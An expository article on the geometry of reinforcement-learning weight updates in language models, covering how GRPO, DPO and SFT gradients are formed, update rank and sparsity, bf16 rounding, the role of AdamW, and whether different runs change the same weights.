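# The Geometry of Reinforcement Learning Updates in Language Models and Its Link to Behaviour

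## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model, and how the change is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Billions of numbers, called the model's weights, determine those probabilities. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then adjust the weights in shorter stages called post-training. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training raises the probability of answers like the ones that scored well.

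Research on the geometry of reinforcement learning (RL) updates treats a model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers study how far RL moves that point, in which directions, and whether a few simple patterns account for most of the movement. RL changes the weights of released models by about a thousandth of their overall size, according to *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026), but it changes their behaviour sharply. This mismatch interests researchers because such a small change might be simple enough to read, predict or edit. Whether it is depends a good deal on the measure used, and several measures are easy to confuse.

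### Weight matrices and training steps

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and outputs the result, h = Wx. The entry in row i and column j of W sets how strongly the jth input affects the ith output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of similar blocks. Each block has attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron, whose matrices process each token separately.

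A training step changes every matrix a little. The training program runs the model on some text and computes a loss, a single number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants. It then works backwards through the layers (backpropagation) to compute the gradient G, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces each matrix W with W − ηG, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Most language-model training instead uses AdamW, which keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares. It subtracts η·m/(√v + ε) from each weight, where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The division gives every weight its own step size, so a weight with consistently tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. An AdamW step therefore moves each weight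 by roughly η, and a common choice of η in RL is one millionth.

### Three ways of training after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The examples come from people or a stronger model, and may be quite unlike anything the model being trained would have written.

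Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences with an ordinary classification loss and no RL. The derivation starts from an RL problem anyway: maximise a reward r while paying a penalty of strength β for moving away from a fixed reference model πref. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best possible model for that problem gives each answer a probability proportional to πref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). One can turn this around and express the reward as β·log(π/πref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, which leaves the loss

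−log s( β·log[π(y⁺)/πref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/πref(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and s the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Some studies file DPO under RL because of this ancestry. In its standard form, though, it draws no new answers during training, and that difference matters for several of the comparisons between methods.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and lets a program check them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. It is on-policy, or nearly so: the training answers come from the current model or a very recent copy of it ("policy" is the RL term for the model considered as a chooser of answers). The aim is to maximise the expected reward, and the gradient of that aim, in the form given by Mukherjee,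 Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, is

∇J = E[ (R(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over prompts and sampled answers, R is the reward, and b is a baseline that reduces noise. Training makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information per answer, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long.

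Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to choose the baseline. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of n answers to the same prompt, and gives answer i the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … rₙ) / (standard deviation of r₁ … rₙ)

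If one of four answers is right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the four are right, the one wrong answer gets −1.73. Answers with the rarer outcome always get the larger advantage in absolute value. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal, which is why *DAPO*, the GRPO variant used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keeps only groups with at least one of each. Because an answer's advantage depends on comparison with the others in its group, GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than older algorithms, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The original experiments used 64.

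The full GRPO objective also multiplies each advantage by the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy that generated the answer. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far one batch can move the model, and it may subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. When training makes only one update per batch of answers, the current model and the copy are identical, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

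In that simple case, all three methods fit one template, which *DeepSeekMath* describes. Each method multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by a coefficient and adds up the results. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. For GRPO it is the advantage, plus a small correction from the drift penalty if there is one. For DPO it is positive on the preferred answer and negative on the rejected one, and its magnitude shrinks as the model learns to separate the two. The methods therefore compute the same kind of gradient but differ in whose answers they use and how they weight them.

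### Each token adds a rank-1 matrix

For a linear layer h = Wx at a single token position, that shared gradient is the outer product of two vectors. The first, δ, comes from backpropagation, and its entry i is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer rises as entry i of h rises. The second is the layer's input, x. A small change dW in the weights changes h by dW·x, and so changes the log-probability by δᵀ·dW·x. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weight in row i and column j is therefore δᵢ·xⱼ, and these derivatives together form the matrix δxᵀ.

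Every row of such a matrix is a multiple of x. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, so an outer product has rank 1. Over a text of n tokens the gradient is the sum of n such products, and its rank is at most n, as Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, proved. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, wrote the version for RLVR, in which each outer product comes multiplied by its advantage:

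∇J for the matrix W = E[ Â · δxᵀ ]

The derivative here is of the probability, not its logarithm, but this choice only rescales each δ. Under GRPO with a single reward at the end, every token of an answer shares the same advantage, so one training step adds the outer products from the good answers and subtracts those from the bad ones.

This outer-product form does not by itself show that a single rank-1 piece dominates what a model learns from RLVR, although Ye and colleagues take it as support for that finding. Suppose a group has two one-token answers, a right one with advantage +1 and a wrong one with advantage −1. If the right one has x = (1, 2) and δ = (1, −1), its matrix has rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). If the wrong one has x = (0, 1) and δ = (1, 1), its matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). Subtracting the second matrix from the first leaves rows (1, 1) and (−1, −3). Neither row is a multiple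 of the other, so two answers are enough to produce rank 2. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used batches of 1,024 with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, which gives as many as a million outer products per step, while a typical weight matrix has a few thousand rows and cannot have a higher rank than that. Whether the sum is concentrated in a few directions depends on how similar the x and δ vectors are from token to token, which has to be measured. SFT gradients have the same outer-product form, so the form cannot by itself explain anything specific to RL.

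### Size, sparsity and rank

The update, ΔW, is the trained weight matrix minus the starting matrix, W. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing this by the norm of the starting weights gives the relative displacement, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, for a single matrix or the whole model. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training.

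For structure beyond size, the standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix maps an input along each direction v to an output along the corresponding direction u, multiplying its length by the singular value σ. The input directions are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The update's rank-1 component is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, the part with the largest singular value.

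An update to a weight matrix can be sparse, meaning that it changes few of the weights, without having low rank, meaning few nonzero singular values. It can also have low rank without being sparse. For example, adding a nonzero multiple of the identity to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes only one weight in a thousand, but the update has the full rank of 1,000. A nonzero multiple of the all-ones matrix changes all million weights and has rank 1, because it adds the same scaled sum of the inputs to every output. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that real RL updates were both sparse and almost full-rank.

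Exact rank is very sensitive to noise, though. Adding even a tiny amount of random noise to the all-ones matrix raises its rank from 1 to the maximum. In their work on optimizers, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use an effective rank, which they define as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the total. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.5 and 0.1 has rank 3 but effective rank 1. Other definitions exist, so a claim that an update is "low-rank" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses.

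The optimizer also affects the structure of an update. With plain SGD, an update is a sum of outer products times the learning rate. AdamW divides each entry by a running average of its past gradient sizes, which can destroy that structure. Suppose the current gradient is the all-ones matrix, of rank 1, and the top-right weight has had gradients twice as large as the others in the past. After the division, the rows are (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), and the rank is 2. In GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, Mukherjee and colleagues measured an average effective rank of about 88% of the maximum with AdamW and 26% with SGD, at similar accuracy on mathematics problems. The gap was smaller for a Llama model. Much of the apparent shape of an RL update may thus come from AdamW. Since accuracy was similar with both optimizers, the improvement evidently did not require a high effective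 rank.

### An update against the weights it lands on

Many questions about RL concern how the update relates to the pretrained matrix, which has its own SVD. The pretrained matrix's principal directions are those with the largest singular values. For example, the matrix W = diag(3, 1), which has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stretches the input (1, 0) threefold and leaves the input (0, 1) unchanged, so (1, 0) is the strong direction and (0, 1) the weak one.

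Suppose a 2×2 weight matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an update adds 0.1 to one of the diagonal entries. Whichever entry it changes, the update has rank 1, leaves three of the four weights alone, and has a relative size of 0.1/√10, or 3.2%, so these measures can't distinguish the two cases. The effect on the output does differ. For a unit input along the corresponding direction, changing the 3 increases the output by 3.3%, from 3 to 3.1, while changing the 1 increases it by 10%, from 1 to 1.1.

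A third change of the same size puts the 0.1 in the top-right corner. The singular values barely change, from 3 and 1 to about 3.002 and 0.999, but the strong input direction rotates by about 2.1 degrees. Principal angles extend this measure of rotation from single directions to subspaces. If the columns of U₀ are the top k output directions before training and the columns of U₊ are those after training, the singular values of U₀ᵀU₊ are the cosines of the k principal angles. Angles near zero mean that training left the subspace nearly unchanged. The same calculation works for input directions and for comparing the updates of two training runs.

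Rotation depends on the pretrained matrix as well as on the update. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical bound, Wedin's theorem, under which the sine of the angle is at most the strength of the update (its largest singular value) divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values of the original matrix. For diag(3, 1) and an update of strength 0.1, the bound is 0.1/2, or 2.9 degrees, and the actual rotation is 2.1 degrees. The same update to diag(1.05, 1), where the gap is only 0.05, rotates the strong input direction by about 33 degrees. A small principal angle can therefore mean that the update avoided the strong directions, or just that their singular values were well separated and the update was small.

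### From weights to outputs

Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. For two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens, KL(p‖q) is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

For small weight changes there is a simple link between the two worlds. Stack all the model's weights in one long vector and call its change Δ. Then

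KL(new model ‖ old model) ≈ ½·ΔᵀFΔ

with an error that shrinks as the cube of the size of Δ; Zhu and colleagues give a proof. F is the Fisher information, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer and the average runs over answers that the old model would give. Written out, ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared amount by which the step Δ changes the log-probability of an answer, to first order. Doubling an update quadruples its KL.

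F is too large to store for a model with billions of weights, but Shiromani computes the product ΔᵀFΔ exactly from the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. At each position of a fixed text, the product equals the variance of the change in the logits, taken under the original next-token probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, each has probability ½, and an update raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The variance is 0.01 and the predicted KL is 0.005 nats, close to the exact value of 0.00498. If the update instead raised both logits by 0.1, the variance would be zero, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the original probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the KL from the first update would be only about 0.0002 nats, some 25 times smaller, because the same change in logits shifts a confident prediction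 less.

If the two outputs of diag(3, 1) are the logits of two tokens, adding 0.1 to the 3 gives a KL of about 0.00023 nats on the input (1, 0). Adding 0.1 to the 1 gives about 0.00098 nats on the input (0, 1), more than four times as much. Neither change affects the other's input. If the two inputs are equally common, the change to the weak direction, the 1, moves the outputs more on average. If nine inputs in ten point along the strong direction, the change to the 3 moves them more. The weights and updates are the same in both cases, so which update has the larger average effect also depends on the text the model processes.

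### Why geometry alone does not settle behaviour

Different weights can compute the same function. In an attention block, the value matrix feeds the output matrix with only a weighted average in between, so doubling every entry of the first and halving every entry of the second leaves the block's output unchanged. This moves the value matrix by 100% of its norm, about a thousand times as far as RL typically moves it. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues preserve the model's function in subtler ways, by rotating the two matrices so that the rotations cancel or by reordering the attention heads (the parallel units of the block).

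In ordinary training, a low cosine between two updates does not prove that the models learned different things. The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B with two random seeds. At the lowest learning rate, the two updates had a cosine of only 0.07, so they were nearly unrelated in direction even though the data and loss function were the same. Yet a model with weights halfway between the two had almost the same loss as either, with no barrier of higher loss between them, and the researchers regard the two as the same solution. Much of the difference in direction comes from their use of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weight matrix W and trains a small low-rank addition BA.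 The matrix A starts from random values that largely fix the update's input directions, but the leading output directions agreed almost perfectly across seeds, at 0.99. Equal loss on mathematics answers does not, however, show that the models behave the same on everything.

Updates of equal size can differ by orders of magnitude in how far they move the outputs. Shiromani calls this ratio leverage when an update is compared with random changes. The KL doesn't measure whether an update improves the answers. Its predicted value, ½·ΔᵀFΔ, is the same for Δ and −Δ, so a step that makes right answers more likely has the same predicted KL as the reverse step, which makes them less likely.

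## How many weights change, and whether it matters which ones

A small relative displacement can come from tiny changes to every weight or from larger changes to a few. In 2025, RL seemed to work the second way. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of public models before and after RL with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model that went through more than 8,000 steps of GRPO straight after pretraining, kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged. In three SFT stages, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same.

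The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices at a similar density, rather than concentrated in a few layers. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between blocks and hardly changed. But Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found most of the changes in the middle layers of the RLVR models they examined. The density of the changes helps explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost full rank, 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum on average. If a fifth of the entries in a matrix with 4,096 columns change, each row has about 800 changed entries, and changes scattered that densely will nearly always have full rank unless something makes the entries depend on one another.

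### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the other weights needed to be trained at all. They trained a model normally and noted which weights changed. In a second run from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, they set the gradient to zero at each step for all the weights that had not changed in the first. With DPO, the second model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3 for the first. With PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, the second model solved 72.2% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), compared with 69.8% for the first.

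The two runs also ended at nearly the same weights. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 10⁻⁵, and with PRIME, 90.5% did. All of them agreed to within 10⁻⁴. Some of this agreement was automatic, because the first run barely moved the weights outside the subnetwork and the second run froze them. If the PRIME run was about as sparse as the released PRIME model, this accounts for 77% of the weights, and a little under 60% of the remaining 23% agreed to within 10⁻⁵. The 10⁻⁴ tolerance is also fairly easy to meet, because even at the peak learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, a weight needs about 200 steps in one direction to move that far.

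The experiment shows that the model could do without the small changes outside the subnetwork. It is weaker evidence that the weights inside were special, because finding them took a complete run of ordinary training, and the experiment compared the subnetwork with full training, not with a random subnetwork of the same size.

### Why the count depends on the tolerance

Most of these models come in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Its 7 mantissa bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is 0.0000000075 for values around 0.000001 and 0.00012 for values around 0.02.

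Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. This works for a weight of 0.02, because any change that bf16 can store there is at least twelve times that tolerance. Below about 0.002, however, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the rule can miss real changes. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which the rule counts as unchanged even though more than a hundred bf16 values lie between the two.

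They replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. A weight w that training has turned into w′ is unchanged if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w|, |w′|)

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical stored values pass. Zhu and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a fixed tolerance marks 1024.001 and 1024.002 as different although both round to 1024 in bf16. This cannot happen with two models already in bf16, where equal values differ by exactly zero. On released models the fixed tolerance can therefore only overstate the sparsity. By how much varies a great deal, as the counts that Mukherjee and colleagues made at smaller tolerances show:

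| Released model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |

The model at the top of the original range, Eurus, thus loses 24 points once small changes count.

With their stricter rule, Zhu and colleagues found between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of RLVR models. This range differs from the earlier one partly because the models are different, not just the rule. The lowest figures come from a 1.5-billion-weight model after an unusually long run of more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. In SFT models, between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights were unchanged. The fairest comparison is probably Qwen3-14B-Base, which one group trained separately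 by each method to similar accuracy in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of its weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%. Under the stricter rule, RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does, but it doesn't leave most weights unchanged in every model.

### How a weight can receive a gradient and stay the same

A weight can have a non-zero gradient and still keep the same stored value after a training step. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured gradients and weights separately while using GRPO to train five models on mathematics problems. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% had the same bf16 value after the step as before it.

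Standard training programs keep two versions of every weight. The optimizer updates a 32-bit version (fp32), called the master weight, which is precise enough to record very small changes. The model runs on a 16-bit copy (bf16), made by rounding each master weight to the nearest bf16 value. A step changes the model's next answers only if it moves at least one master weight far enough to round to a different bf16 value.

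A weight of about 0.02 is stored in bf16 as 0.02002, and the neighbouring values are 0.01990 and 0.02014. The master weight has to move about 6×10⁻⁵, half the gap between values, before it rounds to a different one. At the learning rate used in these experiments, 3×10⁻⁶, an AdamW step moves the master weight by roughly 3×10⁻⁶, a twentieth of that distance. The bf16 copy therefore stays at 0.02002 after one step and changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction.

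For a weight between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ in magnitude, half a gap is 2ᵉ⁻⁸, or between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. A single step of size η is therefore usually lost to rounding when the weight is well above 256η, which is 0.00077 at this learning rate. In the five models, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights are above this threshold, and the median weight is between 0.010 and 0.018. Weight size alone accounts for most of the 99%. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the rest to gradients that change sign, which makes AdamW's steps smaller than η, and to master weights that sit near the middle of their rounding interval.

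One might worry that AdamW sometimes takes much larger steps. The size of a step is η·|m|/√v, and the running average v has a longer memory than m. Once training has run for a while, each past gradient has at least (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁) times as much weight in v as in m, where β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of the two averages. Since an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, it follows that

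|m|/√v ≤ √[(1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)]

With the common settings 0.9 and 0.999, the bound is 10, so a step can be at most 3×10⁻⁵. That is half of what the weight of 0.02 needs to change. In practice the ratio should stay near or below 1, although Miahi and Belilovsky infer this from the sparsity and did not measure it.

The same arithmetic probably explains why the layer-normalization weights rarely change. Their values are often close to 1, where half the gap between adjacent representable values is 0.002 to 0.004, so changing them would take hundreds of steps in one direction.

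### One step against a whole run

About 99% of weights are unchanged after a single step. The share was still above 98% after 8 steps, but over a whole run it falls to between 36% and 92%, by Zhu and colleagues' count. The master weights keep small updates that don't show up in the bf16 copy, and these can add up.

The steps do not always add up. If 400 steps of 3×10⁻⁶ all went in the same direction, they would move a weight by 0.0012, which is enough to change the bf16 value of any weight smaller than 0.5, and nearly all weights are. If each step went up or down at random, the distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and a weight of 0.02 would need about 400 steps to reach its rounding boundary instead of 20. Under AdamW, a small gradient still moves a weight if the gradient is consistent. A weight that keeps its bf16 value for thousands of steps must therefore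 have received steps that largely cancelled, unless its gradient was so tiny that the constant ε dominated the denominator of the update.

Mukherjee and colleagues earlier concluded from saved copies of a PRIME run that 72% of the weights never received an update, 8% changed and later returned to their starting values, and the remaining 20% formed the final subnetwork. These figures describe stored values, and given the gradient measurements, most of the 72% probably did receive updates that rounding hid. In their later work on optimizers, Mukherjee and colleagues also say that the gradients would almost certainly not be sparse with unlimited precision.

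Large RL systems often generate answers on one group of machines and train on another, so they must send the new weights across every few steps. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the bf16 values that had changed. This cut the average transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, and the receiving machines still rebuilt the model exactly. In their second method, several training machines exchange updates but hold back those too small to change a bf16 value until they have accumulated. Models trained this way sometimes learned more slowly at first and then caught up, which suggests that these small updates matter once they add up.

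### Training without master weights

Some training setups have no fp32 master copy and apply AdamW's steps directly to bf16 weights. Rounding then discards every step smaller than half a gap, so these steps can't accumulate. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, the weight of 0.02 would never change.

Shiromani ran SFT and DPO in this way on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share of weights that never changed was 99% at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, 90% to 91% at 5×10⁻⁶, and 36% to 46% at 5×10⁻⁵. At the two lower rates, the same training with fp32 master weights moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far. Pure bf16 therefore changes the training itself, including how strongly the update affects the model's outputs, so a sparse update from such a run is weak evidence of how the gradients would otherwise have changed the weights.

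When training uses fp32 master weights, much of the sparsity may not appear until the model is saved in bf16. Shiromani twice reran the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a published training recipe, using fp32 master weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to the starting model's, compared with 47.9% in the released model. Ordinary training followed by rounding reproduces the released model's sparsity almost exactly, so a process that selects a subnetwork isn't needed to explain it.

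If the sparsity appears because of rounding, larger updates or higher numerical precision should remove it. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a 2025 result from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that it mostly disappeared with fp32 weights, though performance did not improve. In practice, there is little room to raise the learning rate, because rates above about 5×10⁻⁶ made training unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs.

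Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that precision is not the full explanation. Their training software accumulates updates in fp32, so a weight can stay the same throughout only if the steps RL gives it sum to very little. They take this as evidence that RL is biased in where it makes changes, and they trace the bias to the structure of the pretrained weights. The first half of the argument seems right mechanically, because rounding can hide small net movements but cannot create them. Whether the pattern of small movements reflects a real bias toward certain weights depends on how one explains the overlap between runs.

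### Why supervised training changes more weights

The contrast with SFT might come from the RL objective, the training data or the learning rate. A penalty for drifting from the starting model is not the cause, because Mukherjee and colleagues found about as many weights unchanged with the penalty (69.8%) as without it (68.8%) in GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The number of weights that changed depended heavily on the training data. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged, as few as ordinary SFT. Whether the model might have written the training answers itself therefore matters more than whether the method counts as RL. Mukherjee and colleagues reason that the model already gives such answers a high probability, so training has little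 to correct.

Learning rate could also explain the difference in how many weights RL and SFT change, and a survey of released models cannot rule this out because RL typically uses lower rates. In Shiromani's runs without master weights, SFT and DPO at the same learning rate left similar shares of the weights unchanged. But in that setting, whether a weight can change depends almost entirely on its size, so the result may not apply to standard training.

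Evidence also suggests that individual steps behave differently in RL and SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine between each new gradient and AdamW's running average of earlier ones. It was 0.997 in SFT but −0.007 in RL, where new gradients were practically unrelated to earlier ones. The SFT figure is remarkably high for gradients from small batches, and it would be good to see it replicated. If it is even roughly right, SFT steps add up in one direction and soon cross rounding boundaries, while RL steps mostly cancel. The two methods would then differ in sparsity even at the same learning rate.

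### The optimizer's part

RL updates are as dense as they are partly because of AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted unchanged weights in the Qwen3-8B runs where AdamW and SGD had reached similar accuracy, again with the 10⁻⁵ tolerance. AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged, while SGD left 99.99% unchanged.

To find the cause, they removed AdamW's two additions to SGD one at a time. SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients but uses a single step size for all weights, also left 99.99% unchanged. RMSProp, which has no momentum but gives each weight its own step size, left 86.5% unchanged. The separate step sizes therefore spread the changes across more weights. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.01. SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, so the first can cross a rounding boundary when the second does not. AdamW and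 RMSProp move both by about the same amount.

The result held in several other settings. With PPO on the same model, SGD left 99.92% of the weights unchanged and AdamW left 87.9%. In a 500-step run that trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles that became harder as the model improved, SGD left 99.8% unchanged and AdamW 86.7%. SGD's average score in that run was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than AdamW's on mathematics and science tests, but more than 8 points higher on code-writing tests. SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW, so these comparisons are between separately tuned runs.

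Mukherjee and colleagues expected SGD to work because the divisor √v varied far less between weights in RL than in SFT, with a standard deviation about 22 times smaller. If √v is nearly the same everywhere, separate step sizes add nothing. But √v is also smaller overall in RL, and for AdamW only the ratios of √v between weights matter. The sparsity results suggest that these ratios are large, since otherwise AdamW and SGD would change similar sets of weights. The experiments support the narrower point that RL did not need most of the changes AdamW makes. They don't show that one weight in ten thousand accounted for all the learning, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ also hides real changes to small weights.

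### Do different runs change the same weights?

Separate RL runs from the same model change many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with DPO, changing only the random seed. Each run altered 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of those altered in one run were also altered in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the weights altered in both runs made up 59.1% of those altered in one run and 33.2% of those altered in the other, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

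Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, with different data and algorithms. They measured the overlap between pairs of runs with the Jaccard index, the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. In a middle block, the index averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 if each run's changed weights were chosen independently at random. The shared changes formed bands along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the output matrix. Within a single run, the bands appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed.

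The overlap is higher than chance, but the chance baseline is too low because it assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. Small weights cross a rounding boundary far more easily than large ones, and all runs from one model start with the same small weights. For example, suppose half of the weights are small and change with probability 0.9, the other half are large and change with probability 0.3, and two runs are otherwise independent. Each run changes 60% of the weights. Both runs change the same 45%, and at least one changes 75%, so the Jaccard index is 0.60. The simple baseline for two runs that each change 60% is 0.43.

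An overlap like the one Zhu and colleagues measured could thus arise from the size of the weights alone. They find that RL changes small weights more often than chance would predict. The bands suggest that something else also contributes, perhaps that some inputs and outputs of a layer are consistently more active. But a fair test would compare the overlap with random choices among weights of similar size.

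Overlap also doesn't measure direction, since two runs can change the same weights, one upwards and the other downwards. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of different RL models layer by layer and concluded that RL models, unlike SFT models, do not converge on shared directions. Knowing which weights one RL run changed therefore helps predict which weights another will change, but not in which direction.

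### Training a random one per cent

Even if RL tends to change certain weights, training may not depend on them. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested this in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* by using GRPO to train a random 1% of the weights in each matrix while freezing the rest. They tried 20 random selections, or masks, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, using mathematics and name-sorting tasks. Training with nearly every mask worked at least as well as full training. The overlap between any two masks was about what chance would produce, with a Jaccard index of about 0.005.

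The title refers to the older lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network when trained alone, and that finding it takes careful pruning. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that for RLVR almost any subnetwork works if it is big enough. Performance stayed close to that of full training when as few as about 0.05% of the weights were trained, but dropped sharply at 0.01%. Spreading the trained weights across the network seems to help, since training only the first or only the last layer did worse than training a random selection of weights.

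The masked runs needed much higher learning rates: 10⁻⁴ for the 1% masks and up to 10⁻² for the smallest masks, against 10⁻⁶ for full training. To see why, suppose a behaviour depends only on the sum of a million weights, and that sum has to rise by 1. Full training can raise every weight by 10⁻⁶, while a mask with any 10,000 of the weights can do the same by raising each by 10⁻⁴. The masked update then has ten times the norm of the full one, so a sparse update need not be small. A single step of 10⁻⁴ is also large enough to change a bf16 weight of 0.02, so rounding hides much less of the update.

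Adewuyi and colleagues generalise this picture with the Fisher information. They assume that only a few directions in weight space noticeably affect the outputs, that each of these directions is spread thinly across the weights, and that every step is small. Updating a random subset of weights can then approximate nearly any useful step, provided the subset has more weights than there are such directions. They estimated about 44 important directions from the smaller model's gradients on the sorting task. This estimate fits the success of the 1% masks but not the point at which masks fail, since 0.01% of that model's weights is still about 49,000, over a thousand times as many as the theory seems to require. The important directions may change during training, or the very high learning rates may cause the failure. The masked runs did collapse more often than full training.

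The experiments show that no particular 1% of the weights is necessary, at least for small models and runs of 100 to 150 steps. This makes the subnetwork retraining much weaker evidence that the choice of weights matters, since random subnetworks many times smaller can also match full training. The result is consistent with the overlap between ordinary runs, because training that is free to change every weight can still tend to change some more than others.

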